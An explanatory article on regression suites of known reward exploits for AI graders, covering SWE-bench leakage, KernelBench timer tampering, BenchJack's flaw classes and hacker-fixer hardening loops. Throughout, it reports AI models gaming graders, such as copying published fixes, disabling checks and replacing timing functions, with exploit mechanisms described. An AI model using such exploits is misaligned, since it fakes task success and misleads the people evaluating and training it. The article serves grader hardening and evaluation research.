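# Regression suites of known reward exploits: what they test, how they saturate and how to refresh them

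## What is a regression suite of known reward exploits?

A regression suite of known reward exploits is a collection of tricks that AI systems have used to earn a reward without doing the work. Developers keep it so they can retry every trick whenever they write or repair a grader. Software teams use "regression suite" for the tests they rerun on each new version of a program to check that old bugs have not come back. "Reward exploit", or more commonly "reward hack", comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

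The *grader*, which many papers call a "verifier", is whatever assigns the score. It may be a test script, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The *policy* is the AI model whose work the grader scores, and the score is its *reward*. The reward changes the policy during training but is only reported as a result in an evaluation. An *exploit* is a way to earn the reward without doing what the task asks.

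### A fix copied from the future

SWE-bench Verified is a set of coding tasks built from real bugs in open-source projects. The policy receives a project as it stood before a bug was fixed, along with a description of the bug, and has to write the fix. The grader runs the project's tests and gives the reward if they pass. For a time, the copies of the projects that policies worked in contained later version history, including the published fix. A policy could search the history, copy the fix and pass.

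CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term solution contamination for this, because the policy uses information that it would not have in the setting the test imitates. In its 2025 logs, CAISI found Claude Opus 4 looking at later changes to a project, but never at the repair for its task. Newer models have retrieved the repair itself. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The policy found the repair in the version history in 9% of the runs and on the public web in 57%. In 63% of the successful runs, it had retrieved the repair instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

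The copied patch in this example is correct, so the tests should pass it. The weakness is in what the policy could read. CAISI separates this from grader gaming, where the patch is wrong but the tests pass it anyway. The evaluator wants the policy to fix the issue, but the script only checks that the tests pass. In one of CAISI's examples, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a bug that made an internal check fail, and it switched off the check instead. Copying the patch and gaming the grader are both exploits. Repairing either is called *hardening*, which means changing the grader or its surroundings so that exploits fail and honest solutions still pass. A solution can be an exploit even if the model didn't understand that it was breaking a rule. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, explains that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent.

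Jain notes in a footnote that the maintainers of SWE-bench had already removed the later history from their task environments. Cursor was using copies from before that fix, so the later history was still reachable in its evaluation. A regression test for reachable later history, run on every set of environments before use, would have caught this.

### Regression tests, vulnerabilities and weaknesses

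The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added tests that would expose it. This rule has produced thousands of tests, and the test suites must pass before each release. Each of these tests checks only that one previously seen bug is absent. To find new bugs, the developers use other tools, mainly fuzzers, which feed the database enormous numbers of malformed inputs. One fuzzer runs about 500 million cases a day. The developers then add cases for the bugs that fuzzers find to a fixed set that runs with the ordinary tests.

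Security specialists record flaws at two levels. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list identifies individual vulnerabilities in particular products, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the recurring types of mistake that cause them. According to CWE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a weakness can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, and one CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVE records. The distinction matters because a vendor can patch one vulnerability and leave the same mistake elsewhere in the same program.

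All of this applies to graders too, with the grader as the program under test and the policy's work as its input.

| In software | With graders |
|---|---|
| The program under test | The grader and its surroundings |
| A bug report | A newly discovered exploit |
| A regression test | The recorded exploit, which must earn no reward |
| Tests that ordinary features still work | Honest solutions, which must still pass |
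| A CVE record: one hole in one product | One exploit against one grader |
| A CWE entry: a recurring type of mistake | An exploit class: exploits that rest on the same weakness |
| A new release | A new or repaired grader, before anyone trains or evaluates with it |

The version history is one exploit in the class "the policy can read the answer". CAISI found another on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, where somebody had accidentally left a solution in a configuration file that the policy could read. Deleting such a file doesn't stop a policy from reading the answer in the version history. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe classes of flaws in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. They derive eight recurring patterns from past incidents and turn them into a checklist for benchmark designers and an automated tool for auditing benchmarks.

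*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents have to keep extending their own code, follows a rule close to SQLite's. After every successful attack on its graders, the developers added a check and tested it against both the attack and the reference solutions. The reference solutions matter as much as the attack, because a grader that rejects everything would block every exploit on any list. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes a similar problem. Ray ran 80 deliberately faulty tool calls (the structured requests with which a model operates other software) through an open-source validator called jsonschema, which accepted none of them. But it had also failed to parse any of them, so the result did not show whether it could tell a good call from a bad one.

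### Where the analogy breaks down

Software bugs come back by accident, such as when someone merges an old branch or rewrites a function without knowing why an odd line was there. Nothing pushes the bug towards a form that the old test would miss, so it returns in much the same form and the test catches it.

Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so if a repair closes one exploit and another still works, training will favour the one that works, even if the policy can't see the grader's code. Ray showed this with learners far simpler than a language model. One of them kept the answer templates that scored well, altered them slightly and tried again. Against an arithmetic grader with deliberate bugs, it finished with an average reward of 0.967, although only 15.4% of its answers were correct under a stricter grader. In a separate trial, a search through a fixed pool of templates found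 an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 attempts, and within four queries in all of them. These results show that very simple methods can find exploits, but Ray planted the bugs and supplied the templates, so the speeds don't predict how quickly exploits would appear in real training runs.

Security software also faces this problem to some degree, because it has attackers too, as SQLite's history illustrates. For years its developers concentrated on tests that exercise every branch of the code. Resistance to hostile input became a concern only in 2014, when a much better fuzzer appeared, and for a while fuzzers found many problems in code that had been tested very thoroughly. The developers now regard branch testing as good preparation for normal use and fuzzing as good preparation for attack. An exploit suite uses the method of regression testing but has to work under attack, because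 a grader is constantly exposed to attack from the system it is helping to train.

Blocking one exploit in a task can leave others open. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks, in which three frontier models were told to cheat but could not see the graders' code. They succeeded on 409 tasks. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark of command-line work, 47 of the 89 tasks had at least one confirmed exploit. Single tasks often yielded several different exploits.

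A grader can also become less reliable without anyone changing it. When Cursor blocked access to history and the web on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point, while the newer Opus 4.8's fell by 14.1. Both models had previously had access to the same leaks, but the older one had made little use of them. Users can reasonably keep trusting an unchanged program that passes its regression tests as long as its surroundings stay the same, but a grader's surroundings include the models that exploit it, and those improve every few months.

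Missing an exploit also has different consequences from missing a software bug. A bug that SQLite's tests miss gives somebody a wrong answer or a crash, whereas an exploit that gets into training becomes something the policy has learned to do, and there is evidence that learning exploits contributes to misbehaviour well outside the original task.

### Three kinds of reward-hacking benchmark

The phrase "reward-hacking benchmark" covers tests of the policy, of a monitor that watches the policy, and of the grader, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

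Tests of the policy measure how often it cheats when it has the chance. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs that they could do honestly but that also offered shortcuts, and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems in an environment where a policy can easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. Cheating is hard to detect, so *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted the exploits deliberately, which allows software to register every use. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied this method to 89 terminal tasks. It put the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the policy could open, and used file watchers to record each access.

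Cheating rates in such tests depend heavily on the setting. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and a model can pass only by cheating, the models cheated on 78 to 100% of tasks, but on EvilGenie they cheated on at most 2%. These figures don't show whether a new grader is sound, because the environments are weak on purpose and hardening them would spoil the measurement.

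Tests of a monitor, usually another language model, give it recorded transcripts of a policy at work and check whether it can detect cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding transcripts, just under half of them honest, with the exploits sorted into 54 subcategories under 10 broader headings. The best model as of January 2026 scored 63% on detection when it could compare several transcripts side by side, and 45% when it saw them one at a time. Meta's HackBench, published in October in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), is more demanding because the monitor must identify the exact commands that make up the exploit. Its 169 transcripts come from agents doing machine-learning research. The median transcript has 264 commands, of which one is part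 of an exploit. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false alarms.

TRACE and HackBench are collections of known exploits, and their recordings could supply raw material for a suite that tests graders. Their categories fit less well, because they mostly describe what the policy did, such as fabricating results or altering the evaluation code. Someone repairing a grader needs to know the weakness, and two attacks that look quite different in a transcript may depend on the same one. Computer security has separate catalogues for attack methods (CAPEC) and weaknesses (CWE). A monitor becomes part of the grader once a developer lets its verdict cancel a reward.

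Tests of the grader try to find out whether a policy could cheat it, regardless of what any particular policy tends to do. Ray's fuzzing and Wang and colleagues' audit tool are examples. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write wrong patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran the code to check whether each patch that passed behaved differently from the project's own fix. A wrong patch passed on 22.4% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, and on 57.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tests were identical in both runs, and Rajan concludes that such a rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. An exploit suite also tests the grader, but it retries exploits that earlier searches found, whereas an audit like Rajan's searches from scratch.

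### From a public list to a suite

Researchers were collecting exploits before any of these benchmarks existed. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of examples of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. In one well-known entry, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. Thaman still cites the 2020 article on specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues. The entries came from unrelated games, simulators and robots, and the list was meant for reading, with no way to run an exploit like the boat's against a different scoring system.

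An exploit suite turns a collection of known reward exploits into tests that a developer can run on a new grader. How useful the result is depends on what a pass proves about exploits nobody has recorded yet and how long that proof holds, and the analogy with software testing doesn't settle either question.

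## How is a suite built and run against a new grader?

KernelBench is a set of tasks in which the policy writes fast code for graphics processors (GPUs). The grader compares the submitted program's output with a reference program's and then times both. The reward is the speedup, which is the reference program's time divided by the submission's. The grader reads the clock through an ordinary Python function, which the submission can replace with one that always returns zero. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the grader then reports an infinite speedup, however slow the submitted program is.

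Each entry in a suite starts as a suspected exploit. Before it can serve as a test, a developer has to confirm that it is an exploit, reduce it to its mechanism, assign it a class and store it with the verdict a sound grader should give.

### Collecting and confirming exploits

Public reports are an easy place to start. Zhong and colleagues gathered 15 strategies for exploiting KernelBench from its change requests, a post-mortem of a Sakana AI project, and papers by teams that had trained models to write GPU code. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, credits outside groups, including METR and Nvidia, with exposing KernelBench's limitations. Open contests are another source. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, reports timer manipulation and physically impossible scores in GPU-programming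 competitions whose grading code was public.

Developers can also search their own logs for exploits, or tell models to cheat and keep the exploits that succeed. The seven KernelBench patterns in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* came from confirmed exploits in preliminary runs. A collection built only this way leans towards exploits the developer's own models tend to try, so outside reports are worth adding even when the logs already contain many exploits.

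A rewarded attempt isn't always an exploit, even when the model was told to cheat. In an audit by Zhong and colleagues, models with that instruction passed the graders 4,848 times, and a language-model judge classed 75% of the passes as exploits. The researchers checked the first 49 environments with a judge-confirmed exploit and found no false positives, but this check could not reveal exploits that the judge had wrongly discarded.

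Honest work can also be mistaken for cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with two graders, one deliberately exploitable and one secure. A submission that passes the first and fails the second looks like an exploit, but many of these were honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable grader's thin tests had missed. Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests, a language-model judge and detection of edited test files against human review. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the held-out tests added little.

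Some shortcuts are only arguably exploits. For example, a GPU program can run faster by calculating at lower precision while keeping its results within the permitted error. Zhong and colleagues list this as an exploit but call it partly defensible, and they set the threshold for a successful attack at a 12-fold speedup instead of 10-fold to exclude a few such programs. A suite needs a rule for these cases, because every later grader will have to reject any shortcut stored as an exploit, even a defensible one.

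### One entry, field by field

Zhong and colleagues wrote up each strategy as a core idea, the assumption it breaks, a small working example and suggested defences. A regression test also needs an expected verdict and an honest solution to run beside it. The clock exploit could fill an entry like this:

| Field | The clock exploit |
|---|---|
| Task | Write a GPU program that matches a reference program's output and runs faster |
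| Source | Public reports of cheating on KernelBench |
| Mechanism | The submission replaces the function through which the grader reads the clock |
| Broken assumption | Submitted code cannot alter the timer |
| Class | Isolation failure: the submission can reach the grader's own tools |
| Recording | The submitted program, with the versions of the task and grader it beat |
| Expected verdict | No reward, because the grader detects the tampering or measures the true time |
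| Honest partner | A correct and faster program, which must still earn its reward |
| Possible repair | Check the timer for tampering, or run it in a process the submission cannot modify |

The expected verdict has to include the reason for rejection, because a program that fails to compile also gets no reward. KernelBench now has a small suite of this kind, with unit tests that run stored cheating programs and check that the grading script either fails them on correctness or flags their speedup as excessive.

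Recordings from terminal tasks need more trimming than a single submitted program does. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a dataset that keeps a complete copy of each successful attack and a second copy that omits the instruction to cheat and the model's messages but keeps every command and its result. The complete copy is unsuitable for training a detector because the detector could learn to recognise the instruction instead of the behaviour. Only the commands matter for replaying an attack against a test script.

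Suppose a developer repairs the KernelBench grader by checking that the clock function is intact. A variant of the entry passes this check because it leaves the clock alone and replaces the function that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish, so the timer stops while the work is still running. Moving the timer into a separate process removes the weakness behind both versions, since the submission can no longer replace either function.

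Other timing exploits need their own entries. A submission can send its work to a second GPU queue that the timer doesn't watch, which happened in 82 of 250 runs in one training project that Zhong and colleagues cite. This exploit replaces nothing in the grader and works because the timer covers only part of the work. Because the reward is a ratio, slowing down the reference program also raises it. One attacking model that could read the grader's code made the reference do useless extra calculations before each timed run, and obtained a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

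### Replay and hinted attacks

The simplest way to run an entry is to replay it by submitting the recorded exploit unchanged to the new grader. Zhong and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro produce 133 hinted attacks, 49 unhinted attacks and 49 honest solutions for one KernelBench task, then scored the same programs against each successive version of the grader. Because the programs stayed the same, any change in the results came from the grader. KernelBench suits this method because a submission is a single file.

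They argue that replay works as well as new attacks on each version in their setup, because their attackers never saw the grader's code or verdicts and so would have written the same programs each time. That doesn't hold for a policy in training, whose submissions change in response to the rewards it gets.

Replay also breaks when tasks change. Roth and colleagues note that version 2.1 of Terminal Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks. A recording made on the older version may look for a file that has since moved, and so fail before reaching the weakness the developer repaired. Running the recording against the unrepaired grader in the revised task exposes this problem. If it earns no reward there either, the recording is out of date, and its failure against the new grader is not evidence that the repair works.

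In a hinted attack, the attacking model receives a written description of a known exploit and has to make it work on the current task, adapting it if necessary, so the test doesn't depend on exact file names. Zhong and colleagues supplied one strategy per attempt, which shows which entries still work. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, the attacker received all eight of the paper's Terminal Bench strategies together and could choose or combine them. This is closer to how a capable cheater would behave, but it requires tracing each success back to an entry afterwards.

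A weakness of this method is that its results depend on the attacker's skill. On the same 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with the original graders and the same eight hints, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 95.4% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 88.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 23.2%. A developer who tested only with Gemini would have thought these graders far sounder than they were. Hints can also become outdated, though more slowly than recordings. After the researchers moved grading into a separate container, all three models did worse with the hints than without them.

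A developer can combine these methods by using hinted attacks to make new recordings whenever the tasks change, then replaying those recordings after every smaller change to the grader.

### Honest solutions and the two rates

Each run of a suite should produce two numbers:

- **Attack success rate** = attacks that earn the reward ÷ all attacks
- **Legitimate pass rate** = honest attempts that the grader accepts ÷ all honest attempts

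In the KernelBench experiment, automated repairs brought the attack success rate to zero. They also blocked the standard way of compiling custom GPU code, and the final grader accepted none of the honest solutions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody noticed during the repairs because the only honest solution in use was the reference program, which doesn't compile code that way. After Zhong and colleagues relaxed two of the defences, attacks still failed, and the grader accepted 98% of Gemini's solutions and 92% of Opus's, compared with 98% and 90% before any repairs. The unrepaired grader is a necessary baseline because some honest attempts are wrong, and a sound grader should reject them.

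Storing more honest solutions helps, but no stored set covers every legitimate approach, so some of the honest attempts run against a grader have to be new. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, one repaired grader accepted all 11 recorded solutions to an image-classification task, then rejected a new one that relied on a file the grader no longer received.

Both rates can count attempts or tasks. A per-task rate is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, *n* attempts per task would give a per-task rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Before any repairs, Gemini's unhinted attacks on 77 Terminal Bench tasks passed the grader in 39.2% of attempts and, with three attempts each, on 55.8% of tasks. The formula gives about 78%, but the real figure is lower because successes clustered on the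 weaker tasks, while every attempt failed on others.

With hints, the gap between the per-attempt and per-task success rates was wider. Across three pooled sets of attacks on the original graders, 51.6% of attempts succeeded, but every task was exploited at least once. The per-attempt rate better indicates how much cheating could inflate a benchmark score. The per-task rate matters more for training, because a policy tries each task many times and training can reinforce even a single rewarded exploit. Per-task rates rise with the number of attempts, so they are comparable only when that number is the same.

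Definitions of success also differ. The 39.2% includes every reward that a model earned after being told to cheat. When a judge removed the attempts that had solved the task honestly, the figure fell to 31.5%.

### The existing collections

The largest public collection is *Terminal Wrench* (2026), with 3,632 recorded exploits and 2,352 honest solutions by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each entry includes the original task with the recordings, which makes replay possible. The exploits range from faking a program's output to replacing parts of the operating system.

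The dataset's first release in April listed 331 hackable environments. Later papers from overlapping teams give different counts for the audit behind it:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks audited | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Hackable environments | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| of these, from SETA, a set of automatically generated terminal tasks | 238 | 238 |
| of these, from the Terminal Bench family | 85 | 171 |
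| Hackable tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |
| Recorded exploits | 3,632 | 3,632 |

The October paper gives no reason for the revised counts. Since the number of recorded exploits stayed the same, the rise in hackable environments probably comes from how the researchers matched recordings to tasks, not from new attacks. For Terminal Bench 2.0, the difference is large enough that anyone quoting a figure should say which paper it comes from.

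EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built a smaller and more orderly set called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 exploit types, each with its own exploitable grader. The types range from inserting a particular comment to altering the inputs from which the grader computes the expected answers. EleutherAI designed the set to study how policies learn to cheat, and split it into 13 types for training and 13 for testing. After fine-tuning on the training types, two of the models could find about 35% of the unfamiliar ones when asked to look. A developer could use the same split to check whether repairs against some types also stop the others.

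### BenchJack: eight classes of flaw

Neither collection starts from the grader's design. BenchJack, the audit tool that Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, does. It looks for eight classes of flaw:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the submission and the tests in one container, where a file added by the policy can rewrite the test results |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena published 5,000 questions with their answers in its public code |
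| Code execution in the grader | AgentBench ran part of the submitted answer as a program |
| Instructions to a language-model judge | WebArena pasted the policy's answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off |
| Weak string matching | WebArena accepted long answers that merely contained the right one |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench did not count a crash during scoring as a failure |
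| Trust in untrusted output | FrontierSWE read the reward from a file that the policy could write in advance |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gave a container administrator rights and control over its host |

The accompanying checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, input handling, language-model judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions, and the last covers whether developers have attacked their own grader before release. One of the easiest checks is to submit empty answers to every task and see whether any score above zero.

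BenchJack uses a coding agent to automate the audit in three stages. It first identifies which code assigns the score, where the tasks are, and where the policy's output reaches the grader. Next it checks for the eight classes of flaw, with help from conventional code scanners, and records each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. Finally it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a policy during a normal evaluation.

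BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks, and on nine of them its exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving a task. BenchJack reads the grader's code while searching for exploits, so the scores show how exploitable the benchmarks are but are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary policy would find the same exploits.

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. A new BenchJack audit showed that only four repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half, and that SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, among others, were still easy to exploit. Replaying the original exploits alone would not have revealed this, because their success rates had fallen to near zero on almost every benchmark.

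Three rounds of attack and repair on the four benchmarks where repair had helped (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly all to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The choice of benchmarks favoured a good result because these four already had sounder designs than the others. The rounds also didn't include an honest solver, so the drop doesn't show that the repaired graders still accept good work.

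### Indexing by exploit or by class

The failed repairs are a good reason to index a suite by class. They stopped the old exploits but left the underlying weakness in place, so they would look successful on a list of individual exploits. Counting entries can also mislead when some weaknesses have many more entries than others. Of the 15 KernelBench strategies, 11 attack the timing and checking process, three exploit predictable statistics of the test inputs, and one skips redundant steps in the calculation. A grader that blocked only the first group would pass 73% of the suite while blocking nothing in the other two.

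One problem with classes is that they overlap. The clock exploit is an isolation failure, but it also fits "trust in untrusted output", and Wang and colleagues put both labels on SWE-bench Pro and FrontierSWE. Classes also vary in how much their members share. Isolation failures tend to affect every task in a benchmark, so moving the grader out of the policy's reach can close many entries together. Gaps in scoring logic usually need separate exploits and separate repairs. In one terminal task, the policy had to diagnose disks from their data but instead read the diagnosis from the test files' names, which included words like "healthy" and "failing". Renaming those files repairs only that task. *Terminal Wrench* describes its exploits as specific to their tasks, which makes them harder to patch in bulk.

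A developer can run only particular exploits against a grader, not a whole class, so the suite should store exploits individually, with several variants for each weakness, and report the results by class. A class counts as open as long as any of its variants earns a reward. If the suite holds only the original clock exploit, a grader that checks nothing except the clock function will appear to have closed the whole class.

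## What does retesting catch that a single repair misses?

After repairing a grader, developers normally check that the exploit that prompted the repair no longer works. A grader can pass that check even if the repair made an older exploit work again or caused the grader to reject honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues found both problems in their June 2026 study by scoring one fixed set of attacks and honest solutions against successive versions of a grader as an automated system repeatedly repaired it.

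### How the hacker-fixer loop works

The system runs three language-model agents in a loop. The *hacker* tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, the *fixer* receives a record of the attack and changes the grader or its environment to block it. The *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the repair only if the solver still passes. The next round starts from the repaired grader, so the hacker has to find a new exploit. The hacker gets three tries per round, with notes on why its earlier tries failed. The loop ends when all three tries in a round fail, or after ten rounds of attack.

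The hacker can read the grader's code for the first eight rounds, so its attacks in those rounds are informed. Zhong and colleagues recommend removing access to the code after that, so that the attacks in the last rounds resemble what a policy could do in a normal run.

Fixers also share repairs across tasks through a common code repository. When one finds a general defence, such as a way to protect the timer, it adds the change there, and the others copy it into their own graders. Some rounds consist only of this copying, with no attack.

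### Two failures on KernelBench

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 first-level tasks for about a day, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the grader for task 001, which asks for fast matrix multiplication, with stronger models that had not been used in the repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had turned the 15 published strategies into 133 hinted attacks, of which 62% beat the unrepaired grader and none beat the final one. The success rate of unhinted attacks fell from 76% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7, but the samples were small enough that the true rates could still be above zero, though low.

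These results belong to the relaxed version of the grader. With only the reference program in place of a solver, the loop's own final version had come to block the standard method of compiling GPU code, and with it every honest solution. To relax the grader, the researchers gave the fixer one of the rejected solutions and asked for the smallest change that would let it through. The fixer loosened two defences, without having seen the 15 strategies. The researchers then made the same changes to earlier versions, which gives two histories of one grader. The figures here are for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

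| Version | Hinted attacks, as built | Unhinted attacks, as built | Honest solutions, as built | Hinted attacks, relaxed | Unhinted attacks, relaxed | Honest solutions, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 62% | 76% | 98% | – | – | – |
| Round 2 | – | – | – | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 11 | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
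| Round 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

As built, the round 5 grader stopped nearly every attack but also rejected every honest solution. Once relaxed, it accepted honest solutions again but let through 41% of the hinted attacks and 61% of the unhinted ones. The relaxed round 2 grader had let through only 17% and 2%, so three more rounds of repair had left the relaxed grader weaker. Zhong and colleagues don't explain the rebound. Most likely, the over-strict defences did most of the blocking in round 5, and other repairs covered the same exploits by round 8.

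The obvious way to check the relaxed round 5 grader would have been to see whether honest solutions now passed. They did, at the same rate as before any repairs. Only rerunning the old attacks showed which exploits the change had let back in. The result also depended on which model the attacks came from. The relaxed grader accepted only 2% of Opus's unhinted attacks, so a suite with recordings from Opus alone would have shown little wrong.

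The other failure was that the grader rejected honest solutions. In round 11, a copying round, the fixer imported the latest repairs from the pool and then happened to write a small test program that used the blocked compilation method. The program failed, so the fixer narrowed the defence responsible. The grader then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Opus's, because a separate defence ran each timed trial in a new thread. Opus tended to set up its own connection to Nvidia's maths library, which stopped working when the thread changed.

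In rounds 12 and 13 the fixer copied from the pool again. The other tasks' fixers had not run the same check, so the pool still held the broad version of the defence. Copying it overwrote the correction, and honest passes went back to zero. The attack success rate stayed at zero from round 8 to the end, so a suite of exploits alone would have shown no change. One stored honest solution that used the ordinary compilation method would have exposed the problem after every copy.

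### When a new search finds nothing

Asking a capable model to attack each new version, without rerunning the old exploits, can miss attacks that still work. In one reduced version of Zhong and colleagues' loop, the hacker could not read the grader's code and the fixers did not share repairs. On task 001, the hacker ran out of successful attacks by round 2, and the loop classified the grader as robust. When the researchers scored the stored attacks against that grader, 52% of Gemini's hinted attacks still worked. Opus's success rates, 44% with hints and 61% without, were the same as before any repairs.

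Gemini's hinted rate fell to 6% with shared repairs but no access to the code, and to 2% with access to the code but no sharing. Both changes helped the loop find exploits that its hacker would otherwise have missed, but the developer needed the stored attacks to learn that the hacker had missed any.

The reverse also happened in the full version of the loop, where the hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended, several rounds after the last stored attack had stopped working. Zero successes with the published strategies did not mean the grader had no exploits left.

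Terminal Bench gave less tidy results. There the researchers hardened 77 tasks and tested them with eight strategies that people had described in public discussions. All eight tamper with programs that the grader relies on, for instance by replacing the command that runs the tests. Across all tasks, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts that passed the grader changed as follows:

| Attempts | Before hardening | After hardening |
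|---|---|---|
| Hinted attacks | 50% | 39% |
| Unhinted attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

A test with only new attacks would have shown the success rate falling by more than half. The success rate of the known exploits fell by only about a fifth. The most effective one, in which a background process replaces the grader's script when it arrives, still worked in 73% of attempts, down from 87%. Part of the difference arises because the loop can only repair exploits that its hacker finds, and Zhong and colleagues say that some of the human-discovered ones needed creative steps that current agents miss. These exploits therefore don't reliably predict what a policy will try in training today, but they are useful as a record of what a more capable policy might try.

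All eight strategies became less effective, and the combined drop is statistically significant. But the researchers tried each strategy only about once per task, and no single drop is significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A developer reading a suite's results entry by entry should expect a lot of similar noise.

In one reduced version of the loop, known exploits succeeded more often after hardening. The hacker in this version could not read the grader's code, though the fixers did share repairs. After a judge removed attempts that had solved the task honestly, the success rate of hinted attacks rose from 43% to 51%, while that of unhinted attacks fell from 36% to 17%. The researchers' explanation is that the hacker never tried the kind of exploit in the hints, so the fixer left those weaknesses open. The fixer's repairs also added more shell commands to the grading process,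 which the exploits could hijack too. Before the judge's filtering, the rise in hinted attacks was smaller, from 52% to 56%, and could have been chance. Even so, a developer who tracked only unhinted attacks would have seen a large improvement and no sign that known exploits still worked.

### Why old exploits come back

The same exploit keeps turning up partly because graders share code. All of KernelBench's first-level tasks use the same grading code and differ only in the calculation. By the end of the run, 45 tasks had contributed 171 changes to the pool. The final grader for task 001 kept 15 of them, from 13 different tasks, and none came from attacks on task 001. For example, the defence against predictable test inputs came from task 013. An exploit recorded on one of these tasks is therefore a sensible test for all the others. Shared code can spread a bad change just as widely, as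 it did when the pool overwrote the correction from round 11.

Many repairs also never fully work. SWE-bench's maintainers had code that was supposed to hide later changes in the version history, and they believed it was sufficient until recent models began to read those changes.

In software security, Google teams have counted how often old mistakes resurface in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before users can get a fix. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected that year were closely related to flaws that were already public. By June 15, 2022, Stone (2022) had counted at least 9 variants of earlier flaws among that year's 18 zero-days. For the whole of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days. Eight of those 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers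 had used in 2020 or 2021.

The higher share in 2022 could reflect less thorough fixes, but Google also lists better detection of variants and attackers' greater use of them as possible causes. The counts measure how many new attacks resemble old ones, not how many repairs fail. They do show that variants of old attacks were often enough for attackers who had strong reasons to find something new.

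Often the vendor had blocked only the route that the known attack took. In one case Stone describes, a fix for an iPhone flaw checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. In Internet Explorer, attackers exploited four flaws of the same type in about two years. Stone reports that the demonstration attack for one of them still worked after Microsoft released its patch, and Microsoft had to issue another patch in November 2019. Replaying the demonstration once before release would have shown that the first patch had failed.

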